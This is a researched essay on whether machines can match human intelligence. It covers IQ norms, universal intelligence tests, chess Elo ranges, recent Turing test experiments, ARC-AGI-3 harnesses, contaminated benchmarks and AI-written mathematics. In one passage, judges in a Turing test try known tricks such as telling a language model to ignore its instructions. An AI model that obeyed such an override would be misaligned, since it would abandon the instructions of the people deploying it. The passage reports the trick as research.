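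The Perl program may have scored higher because the test norms were old. Sanghi and Dowe's reference list gives 1962 as the date of Eysenck's book, 41 years before they ran the program. If the norms are that old, adjusting for a rise in human scores of 3 points a decade would lower the program's average from 105.5 to about 93, below the average person in 2003.

A rising human average delays a crossing by an amount that is easy to calculate. Let G be the gap in points, m the machine's yearly gain and h the yearly human gain. As long as m is larger than h, the machine catches up after

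G / (m − h)

years. As an invented example, take a gap of 45 points and a machine that gains 3 points a year. It needs 15 years if people stay the same, and 45/2.7 ≈ 16.7 years if they gain 0.3 a year. In general, a human gain one tenth as fast as the machine's makes the wait one ninth longer. The delay becomes serious only when the two rates are close.

If the machine's progress levels off, people may overtake it again. If it stopped 5 points above the human average and people kept gaining 0.3 points a year, they would catch up after about 17 years. The machine would still have been above the human average until then, which is enough to refute the Impossibility claim.

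### Liu and Shi's three curves

Liu, Shi and Liu (2017), in *Intelligence Quotient and Intelligence Grade of Artificial Intelligence*, drew these possibilities as three curves. Curve B shows human intelligence rising slowly. Curve A shows artificial intelligence rising quickly and overtaking it, while curve C shows artificial intelligence approaching human intelligence without ever exceeding it. The curves don't come from data, but Liu and colleagues proposed yearly tests to find out which one machines are following.

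In *Quantitative Analysis of Whether Machine Intelligence Can Surpass Human Intelligence*, Liu and Shi (2015) tested 50 search engines and 150 people aged 6, 12 or 18. Google scored highest among the search engines, with 26.5 out of 100, while the 6-year-olds averaged 55.5, the 12-year-olds 84.5 and the 18-year-olds 97. By 2016, Google's score had risen to 47.28.

Both machine curves fit those two scores exactly. On the first, a straight line, Google gains about 10.4 points a year and passes the 18-year-olds' score of 97 before the end of 2020. On the second, Google's distance from 97 shrinks every two years by the same proportion as when it fell from 70.5 to 49.7, so Google reaches about 88 in 2026 and never gets to 97. Telling the curves apart would take at least one more test, and probably several, because real scores are noisy.

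The test has no norms to revise, but changing its weights can shift its scores. Liu and Shi asked 20 psychologists how much each part should count, and gave 60 per cent to what they called knowledge innovation, which includes making up stories and spotting the odd one out. Every search engine scored zero on all of it. General knowledge, translation, calculation and ranking together counted for 20 per cent. If those two weights were swapped, the 2014 results would put Google ahead of the six-year-olds by 53.5 to 46.5. When a machine passes the human score on a test like this therefore depends partly on what the psychologists think is important.

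The scale's upper limit is also too low. Because 18-year-olds are at 97 out of 100, there is hardly any room for curve B to rise or for curve A to go above it.

### Tests built from the theory of computation

Hernández-Orallo and a colleague tried to define a scale without reference to a human population. In their C-test, from the late 1990s, the test-taker continues a series. Each series has a difficulty k, which is roughly the number of instructions in the shortest program that generates it. In one example from *On the universality of cognitive tests* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2013), the series a, d, g, j continues with m and has k = 9. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x continues with g and has k = 12, because it interleaves one series that runs backwards through the alphabet with another that skips every second letter.

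A problem's difficulty is then a mathematical fact that doesn't depend on how anyone performs on the test. People's scores on the C-test correlated strongly with their IQ scores, but the Perl program did slightly better than people on the C-test too. So defining a problem's difficulty mathematically doesn't show that the problem measures general ability.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a broader measure in 2007. An agent π, which may be a person, an animal or a program, acts in every computable environment μ and earns an expected reward V in each. Its intelligence is

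Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all the environments and K(μ) is the length in binary digits of the shortest program that describes μ. An environment whose description is ten digits longer counts about a thousandth as much. This puts people and machines on one scale in theory, but nobody can test an agent in infinitely many environments, and no general method can calculate K.

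Dowe and Hernández-Orallo describe a more practical version that starts with simple environments and adjusts their complexity and speed to the agent. In a trial of an early prototype, people did not clearly beat some standard learning programs. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo conclude from this that the prototype doesn't measure intelligence properly. They are probably right, but their reasoning shows that they still judge a universal test partly by whether it ranks people where they expect.

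A universal test also has to present its tasks in a form that suits each agent. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo keep the task the same and change the interface, which must neither add nor hide information. For example, a person might see a picture where a program receives a string of characters. By that standard, it could be fair to compare people's scores on picture matrices with models' scores on text matrices if both forms contained the same problems, but the problems differed in the study by Haznitrama and colleagues.

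### From novice to champion

In the early 2000s the computer scientist Hassan Masum and his colleagues proposed a more modest scale, the Turing ratio. It compares a program's performance on a task with people's performance on the same task, and unlike the Turing test it can show how far a program is above or below them. The comparison needs a unit for each task, and chess already has one. In the Elo system, a player rated d points above an opponent expects an average score of

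1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses Elo ratings to date chess programs' progress from beginner to champion level. A program reached about 800 points, a beginner's rating, in 1957. In 2006 the program Rybka reached 2902, passing Kasparov's record of 2851. AI Impacts published similar estimates for other tasks.

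| Task | Machines reach beginner level | Machines reach the level of top players or trained people | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |
| English draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 |
| StarCraft, a video game | 1998 | 2018 | about 21 |
| ImageNet photographs | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

Some of these dates are poorly supported. The chess starting point comes from a graph by Moravec that gives no source. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020), the draughts program Chinook won its 1994 match against Marion Tinsley because illness forced him to withdraw after six draws. The date for Go is better supported. According to Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020), AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player in May 2017, and by October a new version could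 beat the May version in 89 games out of 100.

The human baseline for classifying photographs rests on the least data. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) bases its beginner level on five people, including friends of the researchers, and its trained level on one person who had learned many of the categories. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a forum post, mentions that researchers often test programs only against experts, which leaves no record of when the programs passed beginners.

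In *where the falling einstein meets the rising mouse*, another forum post, the writer recalls being convinced that machines would cross the human range very quickly. They sometimes do, as with photographs, which took three years, but the fifty years needed in chess count against a general rule. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* reports that programs for diagnosing this eye disease started just below expert level and still took about ten years to reach it.

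Chess also shows why the computing power of a brain is a poor guide to a person's score. A beginner and a world champion have brains of about the same size. Chess machines, however, had far more computing power in 2006 than in 1957, about 24 million times more if hardware power doubled every two years. Better programs also contributed to the rise in their scores over that period.

The highest human chess rating has also risen, from Kasparov's 2851 to Magnus Carlsen's 2882 in 2014, and AI Impacts thinks the record is probably higher because players learned from programs. But the best program's rating rose by 656 points between 2006 and 2020, about 21 times as much as the human record. If the two rating lists are comparable, the best program's expected score against Carlsen at his best would be about 98 per cent. The lists may not match exactly, because Elo ratings depend on who plays whom,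 and programs mostly play other programs.

### People alone, with tools or in institutions

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo include people with pen and paper, people with computers, and whole communities among the subjects that a universal test should cover. Whether a machine passes can depend on which of these is used as the human baseline.

Haznitrama and colleagues measured how much a record of past moves helped people in a memory test. People searched for tokens hidden in boxes and had to keep track of which boxes they had already opened. Eleven people averaged 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 when they could see the record. A model that scored 0.95 would beat the first average but not the second. The second comparison seems fairer, because the models always had such a record.

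Limits on the machine matter for the same reason. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, points out that the program AlphaStar compares less well with people when its commands are limited to human speed. Someone who wants to know whether a machine can win would not limit its speed, but someone interested in its strategy would.

Institutions are harder for machines to match than individuals are. If 101 people each have a 60 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. Real colleagues make many of the same mistakes, so the gain is smaller, but an organisation can also divide up the work and check it.

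Premise 2, that human ability stays roughly constant, is plausible at best for people working alone. People with tools score higher as the tools improve, so computing power raises both the human and machine lines on the chart. At the extreme, the tools include the machine itself. People who can copy its answers need never score below it, so it could never pull ahead of people who used it well, though it could match them if they had nothing to add. Suppose the machine gets 90 questions out of 100 right. It falls short of people using it if their checking raises the score to 93, but matches them if their corrections do as much harm as good.

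The most useful baseline for the argument from computing power is a fixed one, such as adults of a stated year using stated tools. H is then constant by definition, and neither renorming nor better software can change it. Someone who denies that a machine will ever match people may instead compare the machine with people of its own day. But if those people can use the latest machines, the comparison is no longer between people and machines.

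## Whether a machine has already passed

If even one machine passes a stated test, the claim that no machine will ever pass it is false. Since 1991, people have announced several times that a program passed a Turing test, and recent experiments with language models have made these claims much harder to dismiss. Other possible examples come from tests of reasoning and mathematical research.

### Early claims

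At the first Loebner Prize contest, in 1991, ten judges conversed with six programs and several people. According to *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, the organisers knew that no program could yet pass the test as Turing had defined it, so they limited the topic and tenor of the conversations. Five of the ten judges thought the winning program, PC Therapist, was a person. Its topic was whimsical conversation, so a reply that made no sense could seem like a joke.

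Cleverbot, a program that reuses things people have typed to it, made the news after a festival in India in 2011. Thirty volunteers each had a four-minute conversation, half with Cleverbot and half with a person, while an audience watched. The volunteers and audience then voted, and rated Cleverbot 59.3 per cent human and the people 63.3 per cent. They cast 1,334 votes, but only about fifteen conversations involved Cleverbot, and votes on the same conversation aren't independent evidence.

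In 2014 a program called Eugene Goostman convinced 10 of 30 judges that it was human in five-minute conversations. The organisers called this a pass because Turing had forecast that judges would be wrong at least 30 per cent of the time. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) objects that Turing's figure was a prediction, not a pass mark. It adds that the program posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, so the judges may have excused its limited conversation.

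These trials were too small to settle much. Ten wrong verdicts out of 30 are consistent with a program that fools about 19 to 51 per cent of judges in the long run, and five out of ten are consistent with 24 to 76 per cent. Kabbach (2025) argues in *Normality and the Turing Test* that Turing's "average interrogator" is a statistical abstraction, the combined verdict of many judges. A handful of judges is too few to produce that verdict.

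### Jones and Bergen's experiment

The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen released a much larger trial in 2025 and published it with a longer follow-up in 2026, as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each judge spent up to five minutes exchanging typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, then chose which one was human. The median game lasted 4.2 minutes and contained eight messages.

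Jones and Bergen tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B with two kinds of prompts, which are written instructions given to a model before the conversation. In the short prompt, they told the model to convince the judge that it was human and gave it background such as recent news and the rules of the game. In the persona prompt, they also told it to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, they included the older GPT-4o, with the short prompt, and ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s.

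A machine's win rate is the share of games in which the judge picked it as the human. Judges who cannot tell the difference will pick it half the time.

| System | Win rate, Prolific workers | Win rate, undergraduates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 75.5% | 69.2% |
| LLaMa with persona | 64.7% | 45.4% |
| LLaMa without persona | 47.1% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 42.1% | 27.7% |
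| ELIZA | 27.4% | 18.3% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 25.4% | 16.7% |

With the persona prompt, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 185 of its 254 games, or 73 per cent. Judges in both groups picked it significantly more often than they picked the real person. Undergraduate judges picked LLaMa 45.4 per cent of the time, which is close enough to 50 per cent to be chance.

ELIZA's results show how lenient Turing's forecast was. Among Prolific workers, this 1960s program came within three percentage points of the 30 per cent that the 2014 organisers treated as a pass mark. Many judges who chose ELIZA as the human said it was too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

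Judges rarely asked the sort of question Turing had in mind. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. The most accurate judges typed nonsense or used known tricks for disrupting language models, such as telling the model to ignore its instructions. Few judges tried either method, and Jones and Bergen could not tell whether the methods worked or whether skilful judges happened to use them.

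The large effect of the persona prompt fits Kabbach's view of what a Turing test measures. He argues that language models are unlikely to pass because their makers want them to be exceptionally capable, while the test rewards ordinary human behaviour, including mistakes. He doesn't claim that they could never be made to pass. Jones and Bergen found that judges who picked a contestant as the human because it lacked some knowledge were often right, so too much knowledge helps judges identify a model. A few lines of instructions seem to have been enough to hide that knowledge from most judges.

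The Impossibility claim covers machines "however built", so for this purpose the prompt is part of the machine. Someone might still object that the people who wrote the prompt deserve the credit. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions, and that a model with none would fail trivially by admitting that it is a machine.

### Tests without a five-minute limit

Temtsin and colleagues reached the opposite result with the older model GPT-4-Turbo. They set no time limit and put the judge and the contestants in separate rooms at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. The judges identified the machine in 36 of 37 games. The researchers also ran Turing's original game, in which a man pretends to be a woman, to find out how often judges go wrong when both contestants are people. In that version, judges were right in only 16 of 37 games.

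On this reading of Turing, a machine passes if judges are wrong about it at least as often as they are about the man. Judges were wrong about the man 57 per cent of the time and about GPT-4-Turbo 3 per cent of the time. GPT-4.5's 73 per cent would be enough to pass, but it came from a different group of judges, so the comparison is risky.

Temtsin and colleagues suggest that time limits may explain why machines passed earlier tests. Their own games with the machine lasted 14 minutes on average, and they found no significant link between a game's length and the judge's accuracy. But judges were wrong about the machine only once, so the study had little chance of finding a link.

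Jones and Bergen's follow-up is a better check. They ran 396 games of exactly 15 minutes with Prolific workers as judges, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. With the persona prompt, GPT-5 won 59 per cent of its games and LLaMa won 56 per cent, while ELIZA won 17 per cent. LLaMa had won 65 per cent of the shorter games with Prolific judges. The difference is less than twice the usual random error, but a drop is what one would expect if extra time helps judges.

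Some of these judges may have guessed. ELIZA's 17 per cent win rate is what we would see if a third of them guessed at random and the rest always identified it as the machine. But random guessing pulls a win rate towards 50 per cent, so it can't explain rates of 59 or 73 per cent.

GPT-4-Turbo's very poor result is therefore more likely due to the model and the prompt than to the time limit. Its prompt asked for formal replies of up to two sentences, while Jones and Bergen's persona used slang. The judges, who were in a supervised room, may also have been more careful than people playing online.

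The longest games, which lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, come from Finland. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) tested ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish in May 2026. They expected the model to fail because it had probably seen much less Finnish than English, and because everyday Finnish differs a good deal from written Finnish. Judges were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three.

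The model wrote its own persona prompt in this experiment. Segersven and Henttonen described the test to it, asked it to suggest instructions for an imitator, and added only a target length for each reply, based on the length of the human contestant's answer. This largely answers the objection that a clever prompt writer deserves the credit for the success, though matching the lengths removed a clue judges might have used.

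Many judges were too confident about language. In 23 rounds of questions, they treated colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author. They were right in two of those rounds, wrong in 15 and undecided in six. They did better when they probed for known weaknesses of language models.

The Finnish result is weaker than the length of the games suggests. Each participant was both a judge and a contestant at once, and judges asked only about five questions on average. The model passed if judges did not do significantly better than chance, which is easier in a small trial. With 36 games, judges would have had to be right about two thirds of the time for the difference to be significant.

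A machine that passes one Turing test may fail another. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a language model knew the facts and the slang but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. This partly supports French, who thought judges could expose a machine by asking about things people learn from living in the world. However, Jones and Bergen found that questions about human experiences were among the least effective at exposing machines, perhaps because so many people have written about those experiences.

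### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet

In 2002, Kurzweil bet Kapor that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and the $20,000 at stake will go to charity. Kurzweil (2002) published the agreed rules in *A wager on the Turing test*.

Each trial has three judges and four candidates, one machine and three people, and each judge interviews each candidate for two hours. The machine must convince at least two of the judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates from most to least human, and the machine's median rank must equal or beat those of at least two of the three people. The rules provide for at least three trials.

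The ranking condition is demanding. If the judges could not tell the machine from the people at all, it would be equally likely to finish in any of the four places. Its chance of meeting the condition in a single trial would then be only slightly better than even, because of ties.

The published experiments fall well short of these terms. In Jones and Bergen's longer games, a judge had 15 minutes for two contestants. That is about seven and a half minutes each, a sixteenth of the time the bet requires. The Finnish games came closer in hours but not in the number of questions. Jones and Bergen say work remains to be done on tests that last an hour or more, use expert judges or reward judges for accuracy.

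*How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) recounts that Kurzweil found the chatbot Eugene Goostman lacking and published a transcript of a conversation with it, although he could have tried to claim victory that year. He expected a long period of doubtful claims that a machine had passed before one really did.

By September 2025, 524 people had made predictions about the bet on the forecasting site Metaculus. The site's *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) put the chance at 85 per cent. A smaller group of 174 predicted that a machine would first pass a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test in April 2029, with a range from September 2026 to December 2033. So most of these forecasters did not think the 2025 results had settled the matter, but they expected a machine to pass soon.

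### ARC-AGI-3

A conversation tests what judges notice, and judges can be wrong about what matters. ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, doesn't depend on judges. The puzzles, all of which people can solve, are like simple video games without instructions. The player has to work out the goal and the rules by trying things.

When the foundation released the puzzles in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.5 per cent, according to its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 per cent in July. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation gives OpenAI's model two scores, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, both from 3 September.

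The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to a puzzle. It tells the model what happens in the environment, carries out the model's moves and manages the record of earlier events. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. It scored 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's features for managing the model's context, the text it can take into account at any one time. A player who has to discover the rules by trial and error needs to remember the results, so better management of the record could plausibly make that much difference.

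The Standard harness figure is better for comparing OpenAI's model with Anthropic's, since otherwise one company might win because of its note-keeping software. The other figure is better for testing the Impossibility claim, which is about the whole machine, including its harness. A person who plays with a notepad is still a person, but if the machine can keep notes, the human baseline ought to come from people who could too.

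The 100 per cent baseline may also be higher than a typical player would score, because a single person might not solve every puzzle, even though people can solve each one. If so, 62.7 per cent is closer to ordinary human performance than it looks. On the more favourable harness, the machine's score is effectively at the human level. The foundation says it is not claiming that GPT-6 Astra is an artificial general intelligence, which is reasonable, because a machine can match people on these puzzles and still fail at other things.

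### Faulty and contaminated benchmarks

Landgrebe and Smith, who argue on theoretical grounds that no mathematical model can capture human intelligence, also distrust the evidence from benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Their main example is SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 software faults. SWE-bench Verified, a smaller set checked by people, became the usual measure of programming ability, and the best models scored about 80 per cent on it.

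In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. Its staff had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. They also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. The problems and solutions are public, so they were probably in the models' training data.

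Memorised solutions inflate a model's score, while tests that reject correct solutions lower it. The 138 audited problems were 27.6 per cent of the set, so the flawed ones among them make up at least 16 per cent of it. If all of those flaws caused correct solutions to be rejected, a programmer who had not memorised any solutions could score at most about 84 per cent, and a higher score would suggest memorisation.

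SWE-bench Pro, a newer test, includes private commercial code that models should not have seen. Leading models scored about 23 per cent on it at its release, compared with more than 70 per cent for similar models on the Verified set. Landgrebe and Smith admit that the new problems are also longer and harder, which accounts for some of the gap, though nobody can say how much without giving people both tests.

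Landgrebe and Smith extend the criticism to other kinds of evidence. After researchers hid the wrong options in a multiple-choice question, some commercial models could guess them, which is hard to do without having seen the question before. When a model marks another model's answers, it tends to favour long ones. On Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two answers, some companies privately tried many versions of a model and published only the best result. For example, if a company tests 20 equally good versions and each score has a random error of 10 points, the version with the highest score will seem about 19 points better than it is, on average.

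All this gives good reason to doubt particular scores, but Landgrebe and Smith recognise that it doesn't prove their thesis. They call benchmark failures "contingent and particular", while their claim covers every possible machine. They conclude that the audits weaken the evidence for general intelligence in machines but are not evidence that it is impossible.

Their objection also applies to some of the results above more than others. A model cannot memorise the answers to a live conversation with a stranger, and the ARC Prize Foundation verified its scores on unpublished puzzles. The Turing test results also bear on Landgrebe and Smith's argument, in an earlier paper, that dialogue creates contexts and shifting intentions that AI models cannot emulate. The models that passed seemed human to most judges for at least a quarter of an hour, though a defender of the argument could reply that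 such short chats give intentions little time to shift.

### Solutions to open problems

A machine can't have memorised a solution that didn't exist when its developers trained it. If its solution to a mathematical problem is new and correct, contamination is therefore a weaker objection than it is to any benchmark result.

FrontierMath, a collection of very hard maths problems from Epoch AI, partly meets this standard. Its problems have known answers, but developers can't find most of them online. In July 2025 the best model solved about 5 per cent of the problems in Tier 4, the hardest part. FrontierMath also contained errors. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a revision that addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems and left 43 problems in Tier 4. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the revised set, or 42 of the 43, according to QbitAI's *The last high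 wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). It then solved the remaining problem, which no AI had solved before.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, 2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that the manuscripts include a result about where the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the prime numbers, has no zeros. Another manuscript contains a claimed proof of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, for a special class of objects.

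Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. If a Lean proof passes, the main remaining risk is that the formal statement differs from the theorem given in the manuscript's title. A mathematician can check for that much faster than they can check a long proof. The other manuscripts need ordinary refereeing, and OpenAI says that results without a formal proof could contain errors. At two weeks per manuscript, one referee would need about 28 years to read all 722.

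For now, the Lean proofs are strong evidence and the rest are claims. Even a correct theorem might already be in an old journal, and the model and its developers could have missed it or learned from it without anyone noticing.

The human baseline is also unclear. A machine that proves what mathematicians have tried and failed to prove has beaten them on that problem, but EQP did the same in 1996 and could do little else. Hundreds of results across many fields would show much greater breadth. But comparing the machine with mathematicians also requires knowing how many problems it tried and how often it produced a convincing but false proof.

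Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics belongs among what they call logic systems, not complex systems. On that view, even a complete set of correct proofs would not weaken their claim about human intelligence.

### Moving to a harder test

When a machine passes a test, people often propose a harder one, which critics call moving the goalposts. For example, the forum post *Large language models pass the Turing test* quotes Jones and Bergen's result and says that nobody should call it a pass until a model succeeds under further conditions.

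If a machine has passed a five-minute test with lay judges, then the claim that no machine will ever pass that test is false, and switching to a different test doesn't change that. The claim that no machine will ever pass a two-hour test with experts is a separate one, and it is still open. Because someone can always propose another test, they could keep making such claims forever and never admit they were wrong about machines in general.

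The case for a harder test is good when the old one would be flawed whichever machine took it. ELIZA's score among Prolific workers shows one such flaw, because a pass mark that ELIZA can almost reach is too low for any program. The 1991 restriction on topics is another. Organisers introduced it to help the machines, so critics are not the only people who have adjusted the test.

Changing the standard after a machine passes is harder to defend for someone who cited machines' earlier failures on the same test. If failing a test makes it more likely that machines can never match people, then by the rules of probability passing it must make that less likely. Someone who thinks passing a five-minute test is no evidence should have thought the same of decades of failures in the Loebner contests.

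The harder test also needs its own human baseline. The bet's two-hour interviews still provide one, because three people take the same test as the machine. Nearly everyone would fail a test that required writing a great symphony, so a machine's failure would not distinguish it from people.

Judges may also learn. The Finnish judges lost partly because they believed a machine could not write colloquial Finnish, and other judges can avoid that mistake now that Segersven and Henttonen have published it. A model that passed in 2026 might fail against judges who have practised on it. That would be a fair test of whether the model is indistinguishable from people, but its developers should have as much time to improve it as the judges have to prepare.

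Someone who holds the Impossibility claim could avoid most of these disputes by saying in advance which result would change their mind. They would need to state how long the test lasts, who the judges are and whether they may practise, which people provide the baseline and what tools those people may use, and whether prompts and harnesses count as part of the machine. Landgrebe and Smith propose a test that specifies some of this, but they don't say what score would lead them to give up the claim, or which group of people it should be compared with.

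Researchers already do something similar when they preregister a study, filing its hypotheses and methods before collecting data. Segersven and Henttonen preregistered the prediction that judges would beat chance, so they had to report that they had been wrong when the model passed.

Researchers also have to fix the number of games beforehand. Suppose a defender of the claim predicts that judges will always identify the machine at least 60 per cent of the time. To have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing that rate from guessing, at the usual standard of significance, researchers need about 200 games. If each judge spends two hours with the machine and two with a person, as the bet's interviews would require, the judges alone would have to work for about 800 hours in total.
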